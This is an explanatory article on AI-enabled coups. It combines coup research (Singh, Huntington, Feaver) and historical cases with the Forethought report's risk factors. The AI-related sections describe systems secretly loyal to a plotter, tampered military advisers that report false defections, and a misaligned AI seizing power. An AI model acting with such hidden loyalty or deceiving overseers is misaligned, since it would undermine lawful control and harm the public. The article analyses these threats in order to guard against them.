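# AI-enabled coups and whether the military could resist or capture a controlling AI developer

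## What an AI-enabled coup is

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many human supporters, such as guarding buildings, watching opponents or running ministries. There is no known case of one. Armies have often prevented would-be rulers from taking power, because using force required large numbers of people, some of whom could refuse. The main questions are whether the armed forces could stop an AI company or a head of government that tried to rule through AI, and who would then control the AI. An army that takes an AI company's systems must hand them to somebody, most likely a government, which may then be as hard to restrain as the company was.

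### Coups and the events that resemble them

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. His coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 per cent six months earlier, but according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), he could do little to keep the military from defecting. This was a coup in the ordinary sense, an illegal attempt by people inside the state's elite or armed forces to take executive power by force or the threat of it.

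Political scientists have argued over exactly what counts as a coup. The most useful definition for counting coups comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which includes any illegal and open attempt by the armed forces or other elites inside the state to remove a country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to guessing what the plotters wanted. They exclude rumours and plots that were never carried out, partly because governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression.

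The same wording distinguishes coups from mutinies, revolutions and civil wars. In a mutiny, soldiers or police defy their own commanders without trying to change who governs, as when Nepalese police revolted over poor food rations. In a revolution, the mass of the people forces the change of power. Student protests led to the resignation of South Korea's President Rhee in 1960, for example, but nobody inside the government had tried to seize power. A civil war can involve large parts of the population with no tie to the state. Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths for a coup, and most coups are bloodless. Fewer than 40 per cent of coups that cause over 1,000 deaths succeed, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab*, compared with 85 per cent of those in which nobody threatens force.

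It can be hard to tell a coup attempt from a mutiny. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military rulers in the capital, Niamey. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reported a mutiny by young soldiers, while allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) described an apparent attempt to seize power. The right label depends on whether the soldiers meant to remove General Abdourahamane Tchiani, which is hard for outsiders to establish now that the soldiers have lost.

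Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, almost exactly half. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of leaders who come to power by irregular means, cites 245 successes by 2024 from their updated data. Coups also succeeded in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, and Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists them among ten in Africa since August 2020.

 

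A larger registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Its total is not comparable with Powell and Thyne's because it starts five years earlier, includes seizures by sitting leaders and adds dozens of events that Powell and Thyne discarded. On the narrow definition, there have been roughly 250 successful coups since 1950. Few took place in countries like those that now lead in AI. Europe accounts for only 12 of the 457 attempts up to 2010.

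### Leaders who seize power from inside office

Powell and Thyne exclude leaders who overthrow the legal order they already head. A sitting leader's seizure of unlawful power is called an executive coup, self-coup or *autogolpe*. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) counted 147 of these between 1950 and 2022 and set aside another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria, which suggests how unsettled the category is.

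Goldsmith looks for a rapid move when identifying a coup. In gradual democratic backsliding, a leader reaches a similar result through small steps, many of them lawful or nearly so, such as packing the courts, filling the legislature with loyalists and shifting powers to the executive. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, uses the term executive coup more loosely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he applies it to the end of such a process. His best example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He concedes that the concept is fuzzy, because nobody can say on which day the coup happened.

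Legality is probably the better dividing line between backsliding and an executive coup, which begins when the leader takes power that the law does not give. But the lack of a clear date is a practical problem for soldiers, because a long run of judicial appointments doesn't give an officer the obvious moment to refuse that tanks outside a parliament would. Davidson also thinks that mature democracies are fairly robust against military coups but have lately looked much less robust against executive ones, so executive coups may be both harder to spot and more likely.

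### Civilian control and the AI developer

Stable states rely on civilian control, which means that the armed forces obey lawful civilian authority and take no part in deciding who governs. Elected leaders set the aims, and generals carry them out even when they think the aims foolish. A general who deposes a president breaks civilian control. Because the authority must be lawful, helping a president cancel an election does not uphold it either.

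AI introduces a party that older theories of coups did not need to consider, the frontier AI developer. This is a company (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) or state project that trains the most capable AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who obtains them can copy them like any other file.

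Weights cannot be used without compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. Training also requires compute. Developers keep most of their compute in data centres, large buildings that house the chips and their cooling and electrical equipment. Troops who seize a data centre would hold its chips but would not necessarily control the AI, because the weights can be sent elsewhere over a cable.

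### The Forethought report and its assumptions

Much of the argument about AI and coups goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Forethought published in April 2025. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask whether a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. They describe what might become possible but do not estimate how probable it is, because they make no claim about how many such people would want to try.

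Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all withhold their help. Sufficiently capable AI could replace these people. Their report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can also control robots able to replace human soldiers completely. They say this is far beyond the systems that existed when they wrote. AI software has advanced quickly since April 2025, but today's systems still do not replace soldiers.

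The report roughly calculates how large an AI workforce could be. It supposes that by 2030 the largest AI company might command about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used each operation as well as a brain does, the company would have the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers. This ten-thousandfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. The calculation covers only cognitive work. Physical work would also require robots, and the report grants that robots able to match people at all tasks would need significant technological progress.

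On this basis Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty** is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group over the law or the institution. In one of the report's scenarios an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty** is an AI system's hidden service to someone outside the chain of command, much like that of a human spy. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, though the report calls this deception basic and easy to discover.
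- **Exclusive access** is the use by a few people of AI capabilities that nobody else can match, for instance in planning, persuasion or breaking into computer systems.

Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous once governments and armies have put AI into important positions. Exclusive access could matter earlier, because a leader could use a superior AI for strategy while every soldier was still human.

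### Who might move against whom

Four actors appear in nearly every version of the problem. The executive is the president or prime minister, along with the officials who act on their behalf. Officers command the armed forces, and the rank and file carry out their orders or refuse to. The developer builds the AI and usually runs it. Officers and the rank and file count as separate actors because automation could remove most ordinary soldiers while leaving the generals in place. Support from both groups has decided coups before. For example, the 1962 coup attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not gain support throughout the military.

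In a contest between developer and state, a company's leaders use their AI to take power from the government or escape its control. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup if everyone involved came from outside the state apparatus. Davidson and colleagues do call it a coup, which is sensible when the result is the same illegal seizure of government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, describes how power could also shift unintentionally, as governments come to depend on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. The extreme, hypothetical case is a controlling developer, one whose AI the state cannot do without and cannot check with rival systems.

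When a sitting leader tries to seize power in violation of the constitution, the leader already has legal authority over the army, so soldiers would have to refuse their own commander-in-chief to resist. The AI developer might help the leader, or it might be an obstacle the leader wants to remove. In the older kind of coup, as in Chile, military officers overthrow the government. With AI, a faction of officers might use machines to replace some of the battalions it could not persuade.

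A defence of the constitution can turn into an attack on it, even if nobody planned this at the start. Suppose a government sends troops to stop an AI developer that has become a real threat, and the troops succeed. The executive then controls the AI and could use that control to escape the courts, the legislature and elections.

In each of these contests, people are seeking power. A separate danger is that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, seizes control for itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a hypothetical in which such a system orchestrates something like the Chilean coup by remote coordination. Making AI reliably obedient would reduce this danger but not the danger of people using AI to seize power, since the AI could be obedient to a single person. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two dangers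 could also combine if plotters unknowingly relied on a deceptive AI, won with its help, and then lost power to it.

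## Why soldiers join, resist or wait out a coup

Officers usually have to choose a side in a coup before anyone knows who is winning. The best-known account of that choice is political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which uses data on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Singh treats coups as coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer may detest the plotters and still join them because he expects his colleagues to.

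### Battles, elections and coordination

Singh argues against two older views of coups, which Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Edward Luttwak's handbook treats coups as battles, which the side with better secrecy, speed and tactics wins. Singh objects that both sides come from the same army and want to rule the country, so they hold back and usually surrender or flee once they start to lose. Other scholars treat coups as violent elections, in which each commander backs the side he agrees with. But most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their politics had little to do with their choice. They had considered their own interests and their soldiers' safety, and had picked the likely winner. They were also reluctant to fire on fellow soldiers or to sacrifice subordinates to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

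The main statistical evidence for the theory is that coup attempts succeed more often when their leaders hold higher rank. Singh, quoted in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021), divides attempts into three levels. Generals usually lead attempts from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle. Enlisted men, sergeants and junior officers up to captain lead those from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts Singh counted, 238 succeeded. Almost 70 per cent of attempts from the top succeeded, and the rate fell with the leaders' rank. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar gap in their own data for 1950 to 2017, although they divided officers by political position instead of rank. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and other officers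 in 29 per cent.

Singh's explanation is that generals can more easily make a coup look as if it has already succeeded, because they know the other commanders and can summon them. One common tactic, which Davidson described on the AXRP podcast, is to assemble the senior officers and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. The plotters may have privately sounded out some of the officers, but the others don't know which ones. If no one objects, each officer takes the others' silence for consent.

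Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that higher rank may bring more firepower, so the battle view could explain the figures equally well. The objection is fair, but colonels are usually closer to the troops and tanks than generals are, and they succeed less often. The figures are also hard to interpret because plotters choose when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as the odds justify the risk of hanging, so success rates measure how much risk plotters will accept and are little guide to the regimes they attack. A general with a comfortable life may wait for better odds than a desperate captain would. The figures by rank therefore fit Singh's theory but are weak evidence for it.

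### A worked example

Suppose that an officer values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | 2 | −4 |
| He stays loyal | −1 | 1 |

If p is his estimate of the coup's chance of success, joining is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) on average, or 6p − 4. Loyalty is worth −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p. Joining is better when 6p − 4 is greater than 1 − 2p, which is when p is above 5/8, or 0.625. The threshold is above one half because joining a coup that fails leaves him 5 points worse off than loyalty would have, while staying loyal when the coup succeeds leaves him 3 points worse off than joining would have.

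If all the officers expect each other to stay loyal, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. If they all expect each other to join, they all join and the coup succeeds. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so an army can go on protecting a government that most of its officers dislike.

Now suppose that everyone starts with p at 0.4, and the plotters come on national radio to announce that they are in control. The officers think that plotters who are going to win manage to get on the air nine times in ten, and those who are going to lose only twice in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new value of p is

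(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Every officer who heard the announcement crosses the 0.625 threshold at the same moment. They join, though they think no better of the plotters than before, and the coup succeeds because they joined. The announcement may have been false when the plotters made it. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that such claims of control are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations".

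An officer who knows that the plotters' public broadcast is false may still join the coup if he thinks his colleagues believe it. A letter sent only to him would not change what he expects his colleagues to do. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* develops this point by modeling how protests help elites coordinate. In the model, elites react more strongly to a protest than the information in it warrants because they know other elites have seen it too.

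The wording of the plotters' message also matters. Singh in effect advises plotters to insist that the important commanders have already joined, and not to argue that their cause is just. The claim has to be believable, so they should not pretend that the whole country has always supported them. The Strategy Bridge mentions Hugo Chávez's coup attempt against the Venezuelan government of Carlos Andrés Pérez. Singh thinks the attempt failed despite widespread support because the plotters' message was garbled.

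A broadcast persuades officers less when losing plotters can make one too. If losing plotters get on the air six times in ten instead of two, the same calculation gives a p of only 0.5, and the officers stay loyal. Television and the internet have probably had this effect. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken over, but President Erdoğan reached the public on CNN Türk through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach thinks Singh's emphasis on the broadcast now looks dated, and that Singh's claim that street demonstrations don't matter should be reconsidered.

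The example also gives every officer the same estimate of p, which is unrealistic. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) model a large group of potential participants who each form a slightly different private impression of the regime's strength, meaning the share of the group that would have to join to topple it. Each person joins if the regime looks weaker to him than some cutoff. When these impressions are very accurate, the payoffs above determine exactly which regimes fall. An officer whose impression is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell how many colleagues will join, so he treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. If toppling the regime takes a share s of the officers, he puts the chance of success at 1 − s. He is undecided when that chance is 0.625, so s is 0.375. Regimes that 37.5 per cent of officers or fewer could topple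 therefore fall, and stronger ones survive.

Real people reason less neatly than this. In laboratory experiments cited by Baker and colleagues, such models predicted behaviour only moderately well, and simpler rules about what others will do often fitted better. The 37.5 per cent figure illustrates the logic and should not guide planning.

### Why a few soldiers can be enough

Many officers stay in barracks and wait to see what happens instead of joining a coup or fighting it. In the worked example, if waiting has a payoff of 0 whoever wins, an officer does best to stay loyal when p is below 0.5, join when p is above about 0.67, and wait in between. Capozza expects less waiting, because the winners purge the losers and a waverer is safer if he commits early. A lower payoff for waiting would reflect this in the example. If it fell below −0.25, which is the payoff for both joining and loyalty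 at the threshold, nobody would wait.

Soldiers who wait out a coup usually help whichever side has already acted. In his AXRP interview, Davidson imagines plotters with a tenth of the army who storm the main buildings and frighten key commanders into silence. Most of the remaining soldiers may support the government without knowing that the others do, and asking each other would be dangerous.

The smallest coup forces on record are much smaller than a tenth. Davidson and colleagues take three examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. They date the Gabon coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. It is also a doubtful example of success, because French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days, so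 the attempt fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test.

The French intervention fits Singh's theory fairly well. The paratroopers had orders from Paris and no reason to care which side Gabon's own officers expected to win. The other two cases show how small a force can be enough when the rest of a small army does nothing. A count of 10 or 60 includes only the soldiers who moved first and omits the others who stood by.

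### Professional pride and the fear of punishment

Singh explains how officers' expectations decide a coup once it has begun, but he says less about why officers in some countries would refuse even a coup that looked certain to succeed. Two older theories of civilian control address this.

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that the safest army is a professional one whose officers are given autonomy in military matters and accept civilian control in return. He called this objective control. Under the alternative, subjective control, a party or class binds the army to itself, for instance by promoting officers who support it. Huntington's theory predicts that professional officers will obey governments they dislike, and that politicians who meddle in the army will make it more political and more dangerous.

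Peter Feaver was less willing to rely on professional values. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he borrowed the principal-agent model from economics, which describes how an employer gets work out of an employee he cannot always watch. Here civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. The military "works" when it does what civilians would want if they could see everything, and "shirks" when it drags its feet, leaks to the press or otherwise pursues its own preferences. How much it shirks depends on how far its preferences differ from the civilians', how likely it is to be caught and how severely it expects to be punished. Feaver would therefore have civilians watch the military closely in cases where Huntington would have them keep their distance.

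In the worked example, suppose that a professional officer would feel ashamed of joining any coup, and that the shame lowers his payoff by 2 points whether or not the coup succeeds. His threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.875. If the shame lowers his payoff by more than 3 points, he will refuse to join even a coup that is certain to succeed, so no broadcast can persuade him. Supervision affects how much an officer can expect to lose by joining a failed coup. If an officer who feels no such shame has an even chance of escaping notice, and loses nothing when he does, his average loss falls from 4 to 2 and his threshold drops from 0.625 to 0.5.

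Feaver built his model for everyday friction between American civilians and generals, and it is weaker for coups. A government can punish disloyal officers only if it survives, so officers fear punishment less as the coup looks more likely to succeed. Professional values don't depend on the government's survival, which makes them more valuable in a crisis, though they are hard to measure beforehand.

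Neither theory gives a clear answer when the head of government is the one breaking the law. Under Huntington's theory, an officer must first decide whose authority is lawful. Under Feaver's, the president may be the person who monitors and punishes officers, so an officer who refuses an illegal order could look like a shirker. South Korean soldiers faced this problem in December 2024, when their president sent them to parliament.

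### Algiers, Madrid and Moscow

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who wanted to keep Algeria French seized Algiers with the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment. They held the city's radio station and announced that the army had taken control. Ministers in Paris feared that paratroopers would land there next. But the rebels could not silence broadcasts from France. On 23 April President Charles de Gaulle, wearing his uniform, spoke on television and radio and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many then refused to obey rebel officers. Air crews flew transport aircraft back to France, out of the rebels' reach. The revolt had collapsed by 26 April.

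The Algiers revolt is hard to reconcile with Huntington's theory, because elite professional soldiers led it and conscripts, the least professional men in the army, did much to stop it. His defenders can answer that years of political warfare in Indochina and Algeria had already drawn the paratroop officers into politics. That may be true, but the theory explains nothing if every officer who rebels is then classed as unprofessional. Singh's account fits better, because each conscript who heard de Gaulle's speech knew that thousands of others had just heard the same order. But the speech was not the only reason the revolt failed. The commander in Oran had refused to join before de Gaulle spoke, and the rebels had never won over most of the army.

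On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards took Spain's lower house hostage during a vote on a new prime minister. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, and soldiers briefly occupied the state broadcaster. The plotters let other officers believe that King Juan Carlos was behind them. The king, who was commander-in-chief, spent the evening telephoning regional commanders to tell them he was not. The armoured division outside Madrid mostly stayed in barracks. At about 1:15 a.m., the king appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitutional order. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered at midday.

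The king had already spoken to the key commanders before his television address, so his private calls probably decided more than the broadcast did. The calls worked because the officers trusted the king and could answer him. The events in Madrid also fit Huntington's explanation, since the officers obeyed their lawful commander. That explanation is hard to separate from Singh's, because officers who respected the king also had good reason to expect other officers to obey him.

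Orbach describes the same difficulty in Japan, where junior officers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo in February 1936. In the first hours, their allies in the senior command seemed stronger than their opponents. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to crush the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it, after which no important officer could support the rebels. Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's view that ideology doesn't matter in a coup. Both could be right, because officers can use a widely shared belief about who deserves obedience to judge what other officers are likely to do.

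The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed despite the plotters' advantage in force and rank. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and according to The Strategy Bridge all the high-level officers supported it. The plotters controlled central television and closed most newspapers. But they left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free inside the Russian parliament building, from which he could reach foreign journalists and sympathetic radio stations. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's camp spread misinformation portraying the plotters as feeble old men whose troops were deserting in great numbers. Some tank crews did go over to him, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the parliament. The plotters called off the attack at the last moment because they were almost certain that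 their troops would disobey.

Feaver's model offers another explanation for Moscow. Soviet troops had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and the politicians had let the army take much of the blame. An officer outside the parliament could reasonably expect punishment for a massacre even if his side won. That fear would have made him hesitate even without the rumours of desertions, though they must have made him more hesitant.

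In all three cases the plotters failed to control what other soldiers heard, which supports Singh's argument. But three failures cannot show that communication decides coups in general. The Strategy Bridge describes a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters did control the message, and kept senior officers from opposing them in what Singh calls a "fog of coup". Loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested the plotters. Communication probably decides the outcome when most officers are near their threshold, and matters much less when enough of them have firm loyalties.

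### How AI could make a coup look finished

Under Singh's theory, a plotter who controls what officers believe about each other does not need to replace them with machines. Davidson and colleagues touch on this when they warn that AI systems secretly loyal to a plotter could give the plotter's opponents misleading advice.

If commanders across an army use the same AI adviser to summarise incoming reports and track friendly units, each may ask it during a crisis what the others are doing. Someone who had tampered with the system could make it report to all of them that most of the army had joined the coup. Commanders might trust this more than a radio announcement from people with an obvious motive to lie, because the adviser may have been right every day for years. The message could also be tailored to each commander, so that one reads that his own battalions would refuse to fight and another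 that his closest friend has joined.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much effect such trust could have. Suppose the officers start with p at only 0.2, so the coup looks likely to fail. They believe the adviser would report mass defections in 95 per cent of coups that will succeed and 10 per cent of those that will fail. If it falsely reports mass defections, p rises to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 0.70, which is enough for all of them to join. This report has more effect than the radio broadcast did, despite the lower starting point, only because the officers trust its source. If they knew that someone had compromised the adviser, the report would barely change p.

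Plotters who controlled military communications could achieve a similar effect without making any false statement. In the meeting that Davidson describes, they depend on each officer keeping quiet out of fear. They could produce the same silence over a network by delaying or deleting messages from commanders who object, so that each of those commanders would conclude that he was alone. A sitting president attempting an executive coup might not have to break into the network, since the official channels already carry his orders. The plotters would not have to persuade everyone, either. Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed if 10 per cent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. The same reasoning applies to human commanders whom a false report keeps in barracks.

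An independent channel helps because it lets officers check the report. Suppose that, after reading it, they hear over a separate radio link that neighbouring units are still loyal, and they consider such news four times as likely if the coup is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. Their estimate of the coup's chance of success drops from 0.70 to about 0.37, and they stay loyal. The second channel must be separate. If the radio operators are repeating what the adviser told them, or a second AI system reads the same corrupted feed, the officers have heard one source twice and should not change their estimate. This is one reason to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

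A channel that let commanders reach each other, the legislature and the courts without going through the AI adviser would combine the advantages that soldiers had in Algeria and Spain. The conscripts in Algeria could hear de Gaulle without going through their own officers, and they knew that others were listening. The Spanish commanders could question the king and recognise his voice. A familiar voice is weaker proof now that AI can imitate it, so officers would need to agree beforehand on another way to prove their identity.

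Plotters could use the same channel to organise, and contradictory reports might leave officers too uncertain to act, which would favour whoever had moved first. More accurate information would not always help the constitutional side, since Yeltsin's camp won partly by exaggerating how many soldiers had deserted. Armies could reduce the danger from confusion by deciding in advance what a commander must do when he cannot verify his orders. A rule that simply told him to stay in barracks would help the plotters, so it would have to name the institutions he should protect until he could reach someone he trusted.

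## Armed forces that cannot refuse an order

Plotters who deceive officers still depend on them, and the officers may check a false report or disbelieve it. Davidson and colleagues describe a more thorough solution, which is to have machines carry out the orders. If machines loyal only to him did the work that unlawful rule now requires of many people, a leader could give an illegal order without worrying that anyone would refuse it. He would not have to automate the whole army, because a small force can be enough. South Korea's martial law of December 2024 is probably the best recent case for testing this argument, since the courts have examined in detail who obeyed that night and who hesitated.

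### Why rulers have needed willing people

The report cites the Saturday Night Massacre as one example of subordinates checking a leader. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. The example is imperfect because Nixon needed only one willing official and found him the same evening. The refusals worked more slowly, by alerting Congress and the public, and Nixon left office within ten months. Soldiers are harder to replace that quickly because a military operation needs many of them at once.

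*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work of economies, cultures and states. It argues that a government's dependence on its police, intelligence services and army restrains it even when nobody is plotting a coup. The government cannot treat the people in these forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand by while someone else did. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as organisations. If they don't, the population can still protest or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of these checks by automating much of the security forces and by helping governments predict unrest and shut it down early.

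Rulers have tried to loosen these ties before. Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis and bars Shia citizens from its armed forces and security services. Foreign police are less likely to have relatives among the protesters, but they can still refuse an order or go home.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments can automate without anyone wanting a coup. They do so because rival states are automating, because software is more efficient than officials, and because AI systems, if they stay under control, don't form factions or object on grounds of conscience. An elected government could therefore, for ordinary reasons, remove the check that human soldiers provide, and a later leader could take advantage of its absence. This seems a likelier beginning than a president buying robots with a coup in mind. The evidence is indirect, however. The paper compares automated states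 with those that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Oil states still need soldiers, so they show what can happen when a government stops needing taxpayers. Any claim about a government that also stopped needing soldiers is an extrapolation.

### How an army might build in loyalty to one person

Davidson and colleagues concede that military AI would not be blindly loyal to a leader by default, because armies understand the importance of a sound chain of command and people would examine such systems closely before buying them. But they give several reasons why an army might still adopt a flawed command structure.

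A leader can press for AI systems loyal to him without planning a coup. The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey him sounds like a demand for ordinary discipline. In one scenario by Davidson and colleagues, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch, tells it to prioritise his directives and allows only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let the programme go ahead. A leader who worried about his successors might prefer a rule that bound him as well as them. Davidson and colleagues point out that George Washington and most later presidents chose not to seek a third term.

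It is also hard to specify how a military AI should follow the law. Military AI now follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for ensuring that those instructions are legal. If an army removed the operators and changed nothing else, nobody in the unit would be responsible for checking that orders were legal. A system that judged legality for itself would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was lawful. Commanders may be reluctant, with some reason, to trust it with that judgement. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may disagree about what the law is, and an AI system may have less information about the situation than a soldier on the spot. Someone could also give it false reports or retrain it on false claims. Designers who distrusted its judgement might tell it to follow the letter of the law, but a leader with a powerful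 AI adviser could then search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

War, or the fear of it, would leave less time to settle these questions. Davidson and colleagues expect millions of AI systems doing research to speed up weapons development so much that any state that waited would fall behind its rivals. Warnings about coups might then sound speculative beside the danger of losing a war. A pandemic or unrest could have a similar effect if a head of state used emergency powers to deploy AI with little oversight. All of this shows how an army could make the mistake, but not how likely it is to do so, since no army has yet had to make the choice.

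A plotter would also need to know how the machines would behave. According to the report, an army is unlikely to train AI specifically to take part in coups, and more likely to deploy systems whose training did not cover the subject. Such a system might obey an order to surround parliament as it would any other order, or it might refuse, and even its developers might not know which. That uncertainty should deter a cautious plotter, but a commander with access to the software could probably test the order repeatedly in simulation without revealing the plot, which he could not do with a battalion.

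### How few machines might be enough

Since a few dozen soldiers have sometimes been enough to depose a president, a plotter might not need many machines. Automation could also make a coup less likely to fail because someone refuses an order. If a coup depends on 20 officers, any of whom could stop it, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI system took their place, and that system had a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey would be close to 90 per cent, because identical copies with the same instructions would tend to respond alike.

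Comparing one AI system with 20 officers who decide independently whether to obey an order exaggerates the difference. Officers watch each other, which affects their decisions, and many operations would survive one refusal in 20. Relying on one system could also hurt a coup plotter, who would lose his whole force at once if it refused. Still, he would have to win over only that system, or whoever controls it, instead of 20 people who might warn somebody.

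### South Korea, 3 December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, after holding eleven hearings and examining 16 witnesses, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In February 2026 a Seoul criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed.

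Yoon's planning was crude. The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life* gives the criminal court's summary of its findings. The judges found that Yoon had decided on 1 December to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary, and had left the details to his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. They rejected the prosecution's claim that he had prepared for about a year. Kim was worried about secrecy and possible resistance, so he only hinted at part of the plan to the commanders, who guessed the rest. They believed that as soldiers they had to obey, but they also thought that what Kim described might never happen.

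Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. His decree banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties. Police closed the Assembly's gates, let lawmakers through for about half an hour after 11 p.m., and then closed them again. The Constitutional Court found in its verdict, published in English as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, that Yoon had telephoned the national police chief six times and that the chief had ordered a complete blockade. Some lawmakers, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the walls.

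The special forces were meanwhile waiting for permission to fly. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command, which controls the restricted airspace over central Seoul, later testified that he had held up their helicopters because nobody had explained the purpose of the flight. This delayed them by about 40 minutes. Troops entered the Assembly grounds around midnight, including the 707th Special Mission Group and the 1st Airborne Special Forces Brigade, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*. Some broke windows and climbed into the main building.

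At about half past midnight, Yoon called Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Army Special Warfare Command. He said there did not yet seem to be enough lawmakers for a vote, and told Kwak to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) reports that the criminal court also believed commanders who testified that Yoon had told them to fire guns if they had to. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, passed an order to remove lawmakers to Colonel Cho Sung-hyun. Cho told the Constitutional Court that he had asked Lee to reconsider and had told troops still on their way not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly.

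Assembly staff had piled furniture against the doors, and the soldiers never forced their way into the chamber. Shortly after 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present voted to demand an end to martial law. The cabinet lifted it at 4:30 a.m.

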